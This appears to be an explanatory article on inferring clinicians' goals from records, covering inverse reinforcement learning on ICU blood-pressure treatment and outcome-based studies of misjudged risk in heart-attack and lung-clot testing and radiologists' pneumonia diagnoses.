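To simulate a treatment, the program searches the records for patients in similar states who received it, and takes the next state from one of those patients. If it finds too few, it widens the search or uses the closest available treatment. This *nearest-neighbor* method keeps simulated patients close to real ones. But patients who received a high dose may have been sicker in unmeasured ways. The method does not correct for this, so it may make a helpful drug look harmful.

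The simulation is also unreliable for treatments that doctors rarely gave. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez started the process from a policy they had trained to imitate the doctors, so that it would begin with well-documented decisions.

### Five measurements in three ranges

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez gave the reward a discrete structure because intensivists told them that clinicians think of a patient's condition that way, judging a blood pressure, for example, as acceptable or concerning. With clinicians' advice, they chose five measurements: mean blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, and the blood levels of creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (which rises when tissues lack oxygen). A neural network that works like a decision tree learned two cutoffs for each measurement, dividing it into low, medium and high. That gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or cells, each with its own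 reward. A penalty on nonzero rewards left only about 73 cells in use.

The structure explains why there are only five measurements. The records contained 18, and three ranges of each would have produced 387 million cells.

On patients held out from training, the imitation policy matched 73.7% of the doctors' actions. The policy based on a flexible reward, which used an ordinary neural network in place of the cells, matched 71.1%, and the policy based on the readable reward matched 64.4%. Most misses were off by one dose level. The readable version did worst at high doses, where Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suspect that doctors were considering factors outside the five measurements. Patients on high doses are presumably also those for whom the tradeoff between pressure and side effects matters most.

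The flexible and readable rewards are quite different, although they came from the same records. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez tried to summarize the flexible reward with a decision tree of 243 leaves, the typical error was 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that many rewards could explain the same decisions, and say they use this freedom to pick a readable one. That is a sensible choice for an analyst, but it isn't evidence about the doctors' real goals, which may be hard to read.

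### What the intensivist accepted

The intensivist agreed with the broad pattern. The reward rose with blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed are what fluids and vasopressors are meant to improve. The effects of heart rate, lactate and creatinine also matched his view of better health. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez suggest that doctors may be protecting these without explicitly aiming to.

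The cutoff for low urine output matched the one the clinician would act on. The cutoff for low blood pressure, about 47 millimeters of mercury (mmHg), was lower than he expected, but he thought it could make sense because a doctor might act at 55 mmHg to avoid reaching 47.

The intensivist found the middle of the scale odd. In some cells there, the reward penalized creatinine more than blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors do little to change creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez think this may reflect the reward's imperfect match with doctors' decisions. They also report that the highest and lowest cells stayed much the same each time they ran the program, but the order of the middle cells changed, so the part of the reward he questioned was also unreliable across runs.

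Any doctor would agree that a patient with low pressure, little urine and a racing heart is worse off than one whose measurements are all normal. Doctors are more likely to differ over patients with mixed signs, such as acceptable pressure but failing kidneys. These cases are the most important for learning what doctors value, but the method gave no stable answer for them.

His reading of the 47 mmHg cutoff shows another weakness of such reviews. The number made sense as a pressure doctors want to avoid, but 55 would also have made sense, as the pressure at which they act. If a reviewer can find a reason for either number, approval is weak evidence that the one in the reward is right. A stricter test would be to mix the recovered reward with altered versions, all unlabeled, and ask several intensivists to pick it out.

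### When the reviewer shares the doctors' bias

After seeing the reward, the intensivist was more confident that doctors' behavior matched the goals he believed he and his colleagues were pursuing. This agreement has some value because what doctors say and what they do are different kinds of evidence. A review can also catch reversed signs and absurd cutoffs. But if the reviewer shares the doctors' false belief about treatment, he or she will approve a reward that contains it.

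For example, suppose doctors treating low blood pressure want patients to survive and believe that raising the pressure well above the usual minimum helps. IRL would represent that belief as a preference for high pressure, and a colleague with the same training would find the preference reasonable.

Some evidence suggests that such a belief would be wrong. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026) gives the current guideline as a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg. *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) summarizes four randomized trials with 3,873 patients whose blood vessels had widened dangerously, most often because of infection. Higher targets raised the death rate at 28 days by 3.4 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 29 patients. In one trial, patients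 under usual care had a median pressure of 72 to 73 mmHg, and across the trials even patients assigned lower targets had pressures above those targets. Doctors therefore seem to lean toward higher pressure.

The case against higher targets is not settled. Long and Gottlieb consider the certainty of the evidence low, and the standard analysis found no significant difference in deaths at 90 days. *Impact of Elevated Blood Pressure Targets on Splanchnic Ischemia and Mortality*, a review that pools some of the same trials, found a statistically nonsignificant trend toward harm. One of those trials, described in *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality*, compared targets of 80–85 and 65–70 mmHg in older patients at 29 Japanese hospitals and found no survival benefit from the higher target.

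None of this proves that the doctors in MIMIC-III were mistaken. They treated their patients between 2001 and 2012, before any of the four trials appeared, and the trial results are no argument against raising a pressure of 47. But if those doctors did aim too high, evidence from patient outcomes could reveal the mistake, which an intensivist who agreed with them could not have detected.

The mistake would matter if someone used the reward to train a treatment program. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a hand-written reward for low blood pressure that is flat between 65 and 80 mmHg and subtracts points for vasopressor use. If the reward kept rising with pressure, the best policy could be to give the maximum dose. The readable reward levels off within its top range but has no dose penalty, so a program trained on it would have little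 reason to avoid large doses that keep patients in that range.

### Scoring what each treatment would do

Doctors choose treatments for their expected effects, so another approach is to put those effects into the reward. Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020), in *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, call their method counterfactual IRL:

R(h, a) = w · E[Y(a) | h]

Here h is the patient's history so far (not the shaping function above), Y(a) is the set of measurements the patient would have at the next step under treatment a, and w holds the weights. The program predicts Y(a) for every available treatment, including those the doctor did not choose. It then searches for weights whose best policy produces the same average totals as the doctors' decisions, as in Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning.

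Suppose a cancer treatment would shrink a tumor by 0.10 and worsen side effects by 0.15, both on a scale from 0 to 1. If only the next step counts, a doctor with weights of −0.7 on tumor size and −0.3 on side effects gains 0.07 from the smaller tumor and loses 0.045 from the side effects, so treating is worthwhile. With the weights reversed, the gain is 0.03 and the loss is 0.105, so the doctor doesn't treat.

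Bica and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated tumor patients, whose simulated doctor pursued a weighted sum of two predicted outcomes, with weights of −0.3 and −0.7. Over ten runs, their method recovered these weights best. A version that used the history but did not correct for which patients received treatment found the right tradeoff, but its estimates were much more scattered. A version that used only the current measurements failed. The test shows that the estimation works when the doctor's goal is such a weighted sum.

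Bica and colleagues then studied 6,631 intensive care patients in MIMIC-III who had received antibiotics. Their policy matched 83.4% of decisions, compared with 70.1% to 77.5% for four alternatives. Lowering body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. They note that this agrees with clinical guidelines.

But fever and a high white cell count are mainly signs of infection, and doctors prescribe antibiotics to cure the infection. A program rewarded for lowering temperature might do just as well with a drug that reduces fever but does not treat the infection. Bica and colleagues themselves attribute the prescribing to the risk of missing a serious infection, which often outweighs the risk of giving antibiotics needlessly. That tradeoff is the preference most worth measuring, and none of the weights represents it. Bica and colleagues say their model describes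 how doctors effectively behave, and that doctors need not calculate any of these quantities.

### Three causal assumptions and a fourth

Predicting the effects of treatments that patients did not receive requires three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: a patient who receives a treatment has the outcome that the model defines as the outcome under that treatment.
- *Overlap*: every treatment has some chance of being chosen for every kind of patient.
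- *No hidden confounders*: the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

Unrecorded information, such as a patient's gray face, violates the last assumption. Overlap is also hard to satisfy, because hardly any doctor would leave a dangerously low pressure untreated. Overlap conflicts somewhat with the near-optimality assumption, since the more consistently doctors choose the best treatment, the less the records show about the alternatives.

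Even a causal model that predicted drug effects perfectly wouldn't show what effects doctors expected, so the method has to assume that they expected the effects the model predicts. Suppose a vasopressor raises pressure by 10 mmHg but doctors expect 20, and they accept side effects that they consider as bad as losing 20 mmHg. An analyst who uses the true effect will conclude that they value each mmHg twice as much as they actually do.

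### From straight lines to curves

A weighted sum has a further limitation in medicine, where many measurements are healthiest in the middle. It can reward higher or lower temperature, but not a temperature between 36 and 38 °C. Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, replaced it with an *additive model*, which learns a separate curve for each measurement and adds up their values:

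g(s′) = f₁(s′₁) + f₂(s′₂) + …

A clinician can inspect each curve on its own graph, and the model can handle many more than five measurements. But it leaves out interactions that the 243 cells could represent, such as low pressure being worse when urine output is also low.

Chang and colleagues combined this reward with adversarial IRL and applied it to the predicted next state. To correct the predictions for doctors' choices, they gave more weight to patients who received an unexpected treatment. If 25% of all patients receive a drug, a treated patient who had a 75% chance of receiving it counts one third as much as usual, while one who had a 5% chance counts five times as much.

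The first experiments used a sepsis simulator with 1,440 states and a known reward. When the true reward was made of curves, the additive model's policy scored −0.894, close to the simulated expert's −0.883, while the linear version scored −6.449. When the true reward was linear and the discount factor was 0.5, the linear version scored 0.343, against the expert's 0.345, but it had the wrong sign for glucose. So even with the right form of reward and a perfect simulator, a model could perform almost perfectly and still recover the wrong goals.

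For the hospital test, Chang and colleagues used 9,404 stays from MIMIC-III, 29 measurements and 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The linear reward matched 74.8% of decisions and the additive one 74.7%, but they often implied opposite goals:

| Measurement | Additive reward | Linear reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean blood pressure | Rises above 65 mmHg, falls above 100 | Rises slightly throughout |
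| Lactate | Drops sharply above 2 | Higher is better |
| Level of consciousness | More alert is better | Less alert is better |
| Urine output | Much lower below 50 | Less is better |
| Body temperature | Best between 36 and 38 °C | Hotter is better |

Chang and colleagues think the linear model reversed the signs of some coefficients to compensate for nonlinear effects it could not represent in related measurements. The linear model's policy never gave vasopressors, while the additive model's policy gave both treatments more often and in higher doses than the doctors did.

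Much of the match probably came from imitation. Early in training, Chang and colleagues pulled the policy toward one that copied the doctors, and without this the match fell from 74.7% to 12.9%. Removing the shaping term, which is supposed to separate goals from the effects of treatment, lowered the match by only 0.2 points. They conclude that experts need to inspect the reward itself.

Chang and colleagues checked the recovered rewards against clinical guidelines and a reward that clinicians had designed earlier, which they treated as the ground truth for blood pressure and lactate. This check is enough to reject a reward that favors coma, but it is less convincing as evidence that the additive curves are right, because those curves also gave high rewards to a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) near 200 mmHg and to a heart rate of 20. Chang and colleagues call the systolic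 result an artifact of the model and say that such a slow heart rate should not earn a reward. They are probably right, but if disagreement with the guidelines counts as an artifact, the comparison can't reveal where doctors' goals really differ from the guidelines.

Later work on low blood pressure has paid more attention to individual decisions. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (2024) uses a learned reward to flag choices that may be mistakes. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, 2022) looks for the few situations in which clinicians choose very differently and traces what happened to patients after each choice. A reviewer can then consider those outcomes along with the description of the goal, and can see that some colleagues chose differently.

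## Testing for heart attacks and lung clots: using outcomes to find misjudged risk

A doctor who tests patients at a 2% risk of disease may care a great deal about missed cases or may overestimate the risk, and we can't tell which from the decisions alone. Patients' outcomes provide further evidence. If the patients doctors test turn out to be at lower risk than those they send home, the doctors have probably misjudged who was in danger.

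*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) uses outcomes in this way to study testing for heart attacks in the emergency department. A heart attack usually happens when a blockage cuts off blood to part of the heart. Some patients arrive with crushing chest pain and others with little more than nausea, so doctors must decide whom to send for further tests. A stress test checks how the heart responds to exertion. In catheterization, a cardiologist threads a tube into the heart's arteries to look for a blockage, and can open one with a stent, a small mesh tube.

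### Comparing each decision with the predicted risk

The records covered 246,265 visits by 129,859 patients to a large, highly ranked teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out patients aged 80 or over and those with illnesses such as metastatic cancer, since doctors may have good reasons not to test them. Doctors ordered a test after 2.9% of visits. Of these tests, 14.6% led to a stent or open-heart surgery, which the study counts as a positive result. If cardiologists sometimes treat patients needlessly, this definition overstates how useful tests are, so it cannot create a false impression of over-testing.

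Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained an algorithm on three quarters of the patients to predict whether a test would be positive. It used 16,405 pieces of information available when the patient arrived, including age, past diagnoses, two years of laboratory results and the main symptom the triage nurse recorded. They compared its predictions with doctors' decisions for the remaining patients.

IRL infers the goal by assuming that the decisions are good. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead took the goal as given, which was to find, at a reasonable cost, blockages worth treating, and asked whether the decisions served it.

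The researchers divided the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk, then used the same cutoffs to group the untested patients. The highest-risk group therefore contains far less than a fifth of all patients.

| Predicted risk | Tests that were positive | Cost per year of life gained | Patients whom doctors tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
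| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

Doctors tested high-risk patients more often, so they had some sense of the risk, but many of their tests were poor value. On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, well below the common limit of $150,000. That average includes tests of patients with low predicted risk, for whom the cost exceeded the limit. Applying the limit to predicted risk would eliminate 62.4% of all tests.

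The needless tests don't yet show that physicians misjudge risk, since physicians might also order them because they dread missing a heart attack or fear lawsuits.

### Patients with no test result

Under-testing is harder to show. Doctors tested only 38.3% of the highest-risk group, and nobody knows what tests on the others would have found. The algorithm learns to predict test results, which exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test. This is called the *missing-label problem*. Doctors choose partly on unrecorded information, such as how a patient looks, so untested patients may be healthier than tested patients with identical records.

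If the algorithm's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients would have uncovered 2,738 more blockages. Doctors had found only 266 in the same quarter of the data, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider a tenfold increase implausible. They also had electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for some patients. When they added these to the algorithm, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. An analyst who treated every disagreement with the original algorithm as a mistake would therefore have wrongly faulted some doctors who had read the ECG correctly.

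Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore turned to an outcome that exists for both tested and untested patients. They checked whether each untested patient died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or returned with confirmed heart damage within 30 days. Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such an event is above 2%. Mullainathan and Obermeyer claim only that doctors believe in this threshold and would not knowingly send home a patient above it, not that the threshold is right.

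Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had an event, so doctors were right not to test everyone. But when Mullainathan and Obermeyer divided patients into ten groups by risk, the rate was 15.6% in the highest group and 6.8% in the next. These two groups made up only 0.9% of untested patients. The true rates may be higher, because the records leave out nonfatal events if the patient did not return to the same health system.

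Patients' ages are some evidence against the explanation that doctors recognized the danger but didn't test because the patient was too frail for treatment. The untested patients whom the algorithm flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the tested patients (57.8) and much younger than those with a recorded reason to avoid treatment (68.5).

A better check uses the ECG, which is cheap and harmless. Doctors order one for anyone they suspect of having a blockage, even a patient who could not have surgery, because the result guides drug treatment and monitoring. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at untested patients who had not had an ECG, since doctors probably did not suspect a blockage in them. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.3% of these patients had an event within 30 days, compared with 7.5% of all untested patients at that level of risk. Doctors therefore seem to have held back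 some tests for good reasons. But they also seem to have overlooked people, because 4.3% is still more than twice the 2% threshold.

### Differences between shifts

A high rate of heart trouble shows that patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. Ideally, a trial would test some patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the hospital's shift changes as a substitute.

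Triage nurses see patients first and influence what doctors look for. One nurse may tell the doctor that a patient with chest pain is sweating, while another may attribute it to the weather. The triage team changes from shift to shift, so a patient's chance of being tested depends partly on who is on duty. This is a form of quasi-random assignment, in which patients are assigned almost as if by lottery. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed only trivially.

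Mullainathan and Obermeyer found no significant effect of high-testing shifts on deaths across all patients. But among the highest-risk fifth of patients, the death rate over the following year was 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest-testing ones.

The size of that effect is a reason for caution. By one estimate, a highest-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of a test on the tenth of shifts that tested most and a 16.8% chance on the tenth that tested least. If the gap was that small in the comparison of deaths, more than four in five of the extra tests would have had to save a life. Another of their models, which sorts shifts into quarters, gives a 32.3% chance in the quarter that tested most and 5.8% in the quarter that tested least. With that gap, about one in ten extra tests would have saved a life, which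 is more believable but still a lot.

Some triage teams may also help patients in ways other than prompting a test. Mullainathan and Obermeyer reply that such help should have benefited lower-risk patients too, and it did not. This is only a partial answer, because a team especially alert to heart trouble would mostly help patients with heart trouble.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer repeated the main analysis on 4.4 million emergency visits by patients in Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over. They classed 52.6% of tests as unnecessary, and estimated that the number of needed tests doctors failed to order was at least 17.9% of the number they did order. These results make it less likely that the original findings were due to one unusual hospital. But insurance claims contain no ECG results or shift times, so the researchers could not repeat their checks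 for what doctors knew.

### Why one threshold cannot explain both errors

Suppose that a doctor judges every patient's risk correctly and tests everyone above some threshold. Fear of lawsuits, or a strong dislike of missing cases, would lower the threshold and produce needless tests. A wish to save money would raise it and produce missed cases. No single threshold does both. In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, bad incentives alone lead to over-testing but not under-testing, whereas misjudged risk can lead to both. (Limited diagnostic skill can too.)

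Compared with the highest-testing quarter of shifts, the lowest-testing quarter tested 87% fewer of the lowest-risk patients and 82% fewer of the highest-risk ones. This also points to misjudged risk, because shifts that were only stricter about who was worth testing should have cut mainly the least useful tests. Paying doctors to test less might therefore save money on low-risk patients but lead to more deaths among high-risk ones. In a conservative simulation of better-targeted testing, the number of tests fell by 47%, yet 29% of the worthwhile tests went to patients whom doctors currently leave untested.

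### Too few variables and too much chest pain

To find out what doctors were getting wrong, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of statistical models of risk, each allowed to use more variables than the last. The model that best predicted which tests would be positive used 224 variables, but the one that best predicted whom doctors would test used only 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict positive results but had no detectable relation to doctors' decisions. Doctors seem to weigh the variables they use fairly well but to neglect many others that each matter a little.

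Chest pain was an exception. At the same predicted risk, doctors were 16 percentage points more likely to test patients who reported it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest this is because chest pain is salient, meaning it grabs attention, and representative, meaning it is typical of heart attacks.

They measured how representative each symptom is by dividing its frequency among patients with a blockage by its frequency among patients without one. A symptom reported by 40% of patients with a blockage and 10% of those without would score 4. A high score is a real sign of risk, but the hypothesis is that doctors give such symptoms more weight than the risk justifies. Patients in the top fifth for risk from representative symptoms were 16.2 percentage points more likely to get a test than their full risk warranted. That is as large as the effect of moving from the 50th to the 98th percentile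 of true risk. Doctors gave too little weight to earlier laboratory results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this part of their work exploratory, because unrecorded signs that accompany chest pain could account for some of the pattern.

Doctors' goals could also explain some of this testing pattern. Missing a heart attack is harder to defend to colleagues or in court when the patient had chest pain than when the patient had nausea. A doctor who judged every risk correctly but especially wanted to avoid mistakes that are hard to defend would test too many patients with chest pain and too few of the others. The argument against a single threshold does not rule this out, because this doctor has a different threshold for each symptom. IRL that assumes doctors' beliefs are accurate would lead to a similar explanation, that doctors care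 more about heart attacks that come with chest pain.

For the patients without an ECG, this explanation seems less likely than misjudged risk. The doctor would have had to recognize the danger in a patient's old blood tests and then decline to order even a cheap, harmless check.

### Lung clots: how much doctors test and whom they test

Misjudged risk also appears in testing for pulmonary embolism, a clot that blocks an artery in the lung. Doctors diagnose it with a CT scan, which combines X-ray images taken from many angles. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) studied 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009. Doctors ordered a scan for 3.8% of the patients, and 6.9% of the scans found a clot.

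The 10% of doctors who tested least scanned 1.7% of their patients, and the 10% who tested most scanned 8.2%. Doctors with higher testing rates generally found clots in a smaller share of their scans, which suggests that they were willing to test patients at lower risk. If they had tested more only because their patients were sicker, their scans should have found clots more often.

To separate how much doctors test from whom they test, Abaluck and colleagues distinguish the risk a doctor perceives from the true risk:

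perceived risk = β′ · x + α + η

true risk = β · x + α + η

Here x is the patient's recorded characteristics, α is the average risk among the doctor's patients, and η is what the doctor sees that isn't in the records. The doctor uses the weights β′, while the correct weights are β. The doctor orders a scan when the perceived risk exceeds a personal threshold τ.

They estimate the doctor's testing threshold, τ, from patients whom the doctor only just decided to test. If 4% of those patients have a clot, after correcting for misjudged risk factors, τ is about 4%. They find misjudged risk factors by comparing decisions with scan results. Two characteristics that make a doctor equally likely to order a scan should also raise the rate of positive scans equally. If one raises it more, the doctor gives that characteristic too little weight.

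Doctors scanned 3.7% of patients with a history of prostate cancer and 3.8% of other patients, although scans of the first group were over 50% more likely to find a clot. They underestimated the risk after a recent hospital stay by 11 percentage points. They tested Black patients less often than others, although Black patients had a higher risk. They gave too much weight to conditions with symptoms like those of a clot, such as chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which makes patients short of breath. As with heart attacks, doctors seem to have paid too much attention to current symptoms and too little to the patient's history. Their average error was 2.3 percentage points, which is large when only 6.9% of scans are positive.

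### What each error costs

The average threshold was 5.6%. If a doctor with this threshold has accurate beliefs about risk, they consider finding one clot worth about 17 negative scans. Thresholds varied widely between doctors, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, but this variation may not reflect a difference in values.

But Abaluck and colleagues point out that their data can't distinguish a low threshold from an exaggerated belief about average risk, as with the doctor who tested at 2%. Their method can show which patients a doctor misjudges relative to others, but the threshold it estimates still reflects both the doctor's beliefs and values.

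The cost estimates for each problem assume a value of $1 million per life and a 4% rate of false positives, scans that appear to show a clot where there is none. Under these assumptions, the best threshold for testing is 6.2%, and 84% of doctors use a lower one.

| | Raising low thresholds to 6.2% | Weighing risk factors correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | Falls by about half | Rises, from 3.8% to 4.3% of patients |
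| Net benefit of testing | Rises by about 60% | More than triples |
| Loss from the current error, in the sample | $8.1 million | $35.9 million |

Testing the wrong patients therefore does over four times as much harm as testing too many. A missed clot can kill the patient, while a needless scan wastes a few hundred dollars and may lead to unnecessary treatment.

The estimate of over-testing depends heavily on its assumptions. The share of doctors who over-test would fall to 67% if the false-positive rate were 3%, and to 10% if it were zero. Valuing a life at $1.5 million instead of $1 million would also lower the cost of over-testing and raise the cost of missed clots. Whether a doctor tests too much therefore depends partly on the values of the person judging. Misweighted risk factors are a clearer sign of error, because a doctor who corrected them could find more clots with the same number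 of scans, however serious he or she considers a missed case.

### When the records leave something out

That conclusion depends on Abaluck and colleagues' assumption that η, the unrecorded information, varies in the same way for every kind of patient. But people with prostate cancer might often come to the emergency department for reasons unrelated to their lungs. Few of them would be short of breath, and doctors might already be scanning all of those who were. The testing rate would then be low and the scans often positive, even though doctors had made no mistake.

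Abaluck and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They tried leaving out some risk factors, letting the spread of unrecorded information differ between doctors, and relaxing their assumption about the shape of its distribution. The average error stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 percentage points. But they had too little data to let unrecorded information differ between medical conditions, so these checks only partly answer the objection. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's use of later health events is more convincing here, because it does not require the algorithm to be right about patients doctors never tested.

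Doctors may also consider a clot less worth finding in some patients. Abaluck and colleagues accept that this could explain why doctors give too little weight to Alzheimer's disease, since treatment may do less for someone with a severe, progressive illness. But it explains the overall pattern poorly, because doctors also under-test younger patients, who have the most years of life to gain.

### Could any goal explain the choices?

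Both studies assume a lot about what doctors want. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks whether any preferences, combined with accurate beliefs, could have produced a person's decisions. If none could, the person is making systematic mistakes about risk.

Suppose a doctor has accurate beliefs and uses any private information to test everyone whose risk exceeds some threshold. Every group of tested patients must then have an average risk at or above the threshold, and every group of untested patients must have an average risk at or below it. If one tested group has a 2% rate of disease and an untested group has a rate of at least 3%, no single threshold can explain both decisions. Rambachan calls this a *misranking*. However much the doctor dislikes missing a case, moving tests from the first group to the second would have found more disease.

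The test has two conditions. First, some recorded characteristics must affect the doctor's beliefs about risk but not how much a missed case matters. Otherwise, an analyst could explain any pattern by assuming the doctor uses a different threshold for each kind of patient. The analyst can choose which characteristics to exempt from this condition. For example, to allow for a special dread of missing heart attacks that come with chest pain, the analyst would look for misrankings only among patients with chest pain.

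The second condition is a limit on what the missing test results could have been. Otherwise, the doctor might have had perfect private information and left only healthy people untested. Random assignment of patients to doctors can provide this limit. Suppose it gives two doctors similar patients. Among those with a certain kind of record, the first doctor tests 20% and finds disease in 2% of the whole group, while the second tests 60% and finds it in 5%. At least 5% of such patients must have the disease, so the first doctor missed it in at least 3% of the group. Since that doctor left 80% untested, at least 3/80, or 3.75%, of the untested patients have the disease.

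Rambachan uses heart attack testing as an example but applied the method to bail judges in New York City, who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Under the law there, judges are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court. Courts assign judges to cases almost at random, and the 25 busiest judges heard 243,118 cases between 2008 and 2013. Rambachan found that at least 20% of those judges made systematic mistakes, even allowing for preferences that depend on a defendant's race and age. Their beliefs about risk differed too little between the lowest-risk and highest-risk defendants.

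A misranking means that doctors' beliefs are inaccurate, the first condition fails, or both. The first condition is open to doubt in medicine, since research on health disparities finds that individual doctors vary treatment with patient characteristics unrelated to health. It may therefore be better to study several causes at once. Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2024, revised July 2025) consider skill, beliefs, incentives and differences between patients together in their review of doctors' decision making.

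Rambachan's test also cannot detect every false belief. A doctor who believes every patient's odds of disease are twice what they really are still ranks patients correctly, and so passes. But the test can detect that a doctor exaggerates the risk for patients with chest pain relative to others.

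## Reading X-rays and prescribing antibiotics: separating skill from preference

Patients' outcomes can show that doctors misjudge risk. Comparing doctors who see similar patients can instead show whether they decide differently because they want different things or because some are better at telling who is sick.

Researchers call differences in how doctors or regions treat similar patients *practice variation*. According to an article in Dartmouth Medicine, John Wennberg came across it in the early 1970s while studying how different parts of Vermont used medical resources. Tonsillectomies were much more common in some communities than in others. In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973) reported wide differences between neighboring communities in resources, spending and use of services. They took the differences in use as a sign of considerable uncertainty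 about how well the services worked.

According to *Regional Variation in Health Care* (2014), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, average Medicare spending per patient ranged from under $7,000 in some US regions to nearly $14,000 in others. Differences in prices, illness and income did not explain the gap.

Doctors who treat more don't necessarily want something different. Much of the research on practice variation has assumed that they do, for example that they are more afraid of missing a disease or less concerned about cost. An analyst who applied IRL to each doctor separately would make the same assumption, because a method that treats every doctor as near-optimal can explain different decisions only by different rewards.

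### Asking doctors about the same patient

Cutler, Skinner and colleagues (2019), in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences*, asked doctors how they would treat imaginary patients described in short vignettes. One vignette described an 85-year-old with the most severe class of heart failure, who was already on the best available drugs and could not benefit from a procedure to reopen the heart's arteries. Guidelines recommended keeping such a patient comfortable. Cutler and colleagues labeled doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive treatment than the guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they would usually discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of cure.

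Among 985 doctors in 74 US regions, 24% were cowboys and 37% were comforters. These two shares, together with how often doctors scheduled return visits, explained about 60% of the regional variation in Medicare spending in the last two years of life. Patients' wishes, measured in a separate survey, explained much less. Cutler and colleagues estimate that doctors' beliefs unsupported by clinical evidence account for 35% of end-of-life spending and 12% of all Medicare spending.

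In a vignette, every doctor considers the same patient, so unrecorded differences between patients cannot explain the answers. But the answers do not show whether doctors differ in their beliefs or their values. A cardiologist who recommends a pacemaker for the 85-year-old may think it will help, or may think doctors should try everything. Cutler and colleagues assume that doctors aim for whatever they believe is best for the patient's health, subject to financial and other pressures. They attribute the differences to beliefs mainly because their measures of those pressures explained little. Under that assumption, a doctor with accurate beliefs but an unusual view of what makes life worth prolonging would count as having unsupported beliefs.

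Each regional average also comes from only about 13 doctors. The survey may have measured patients' wishes less accurately than doctors' views, in which case it understates the influence of patients' wishes.

A vignette also leaves out diagnostic skill, because it gives every doctor the diagnosis they would have to work out themselves in a hospital.

### Similar patients, different radiologists

In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied how well radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, detect pneumonia, a sometimes fatal lung infection treated with antibiotics. The study covered 4,663,840 chest X-rays from emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration between 1999 and 2015, read by 3,199 radiologists. A radiologist reports on each image to the doctor who ordered it, and the two make the diagnosis together.

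An X-ray usually goes to whichever radiologist is on call. Among patients who come to the same hospital at similar times, assignment is therefore quasi-random, so two radiologists who each read many images should have about the same share of patients with pneumonia, even if nobody knows the share.

Chan and colleagues checked this by comparing 77 characteristics of patients and X-ray orders across radiologists. The differences were small across all 104 hospital units and negligible in the 44 units they had selected because patients' ages were balanced.

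A case counted as missed if the patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one between 12 hours and 10 days after the X-ray order. False diagnoses of pneumonia are harder to detect because, once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether they had pneumonia.

Suppose all radiologists were equally skilled and ranked X-rays in the same order, from most to least suspicious. They would then differ only in how suspicious an X-ray had to be for them to diagnose pneumonia. A radiologist with a lower threshold would diagnose everyone a stricter colleague diagnosed, plus some others. Each extra diagnosis would either catch a pneumonia the colleague missed or label a healthy patient as sick, so lowering the threshold could never increase the number of misses.

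In the data, patients whose X-rays went to radiologists with higher diagnosis rates were more likely to go home with untreated pneumonia. The relationship held in the full sample and was stronger in the 44 units with balanced ages. Chan and colleagues repeated the analysis with all 1,024 combinations of ten groups of patient characteristics as controls, and the relationship never came close to disappearing.

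Radiologists differ widely in how often they diagnose patients and how often they miss cases. Diagnosis rates ranged from 8.9% of patients at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 12.3% at the 90th, and miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates were 0.7 percentage points higher at the 90th percentile than at the 10th.

If two radiologists see similar patients and one both diagnoses pneumonia more often and misses more cases of it, a difference in preference cannot explain it. Whatever either radiologist wants, that one must be less skilled, as long as the two can be ranked by skill. Such a ranking might not be possible if, for example, one is better at recognizing pneumonia and the other at recognizing healthy lungs.

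Economists often estimate a treatment's effect by comparing patients assigned to more and less aggressive doctors. Chan and colleagues show that the standard version of this method, which ignores differences in doctors' skill, would absurdly imply that diagnosing pneumonia, and so giving antibiotics, makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia.

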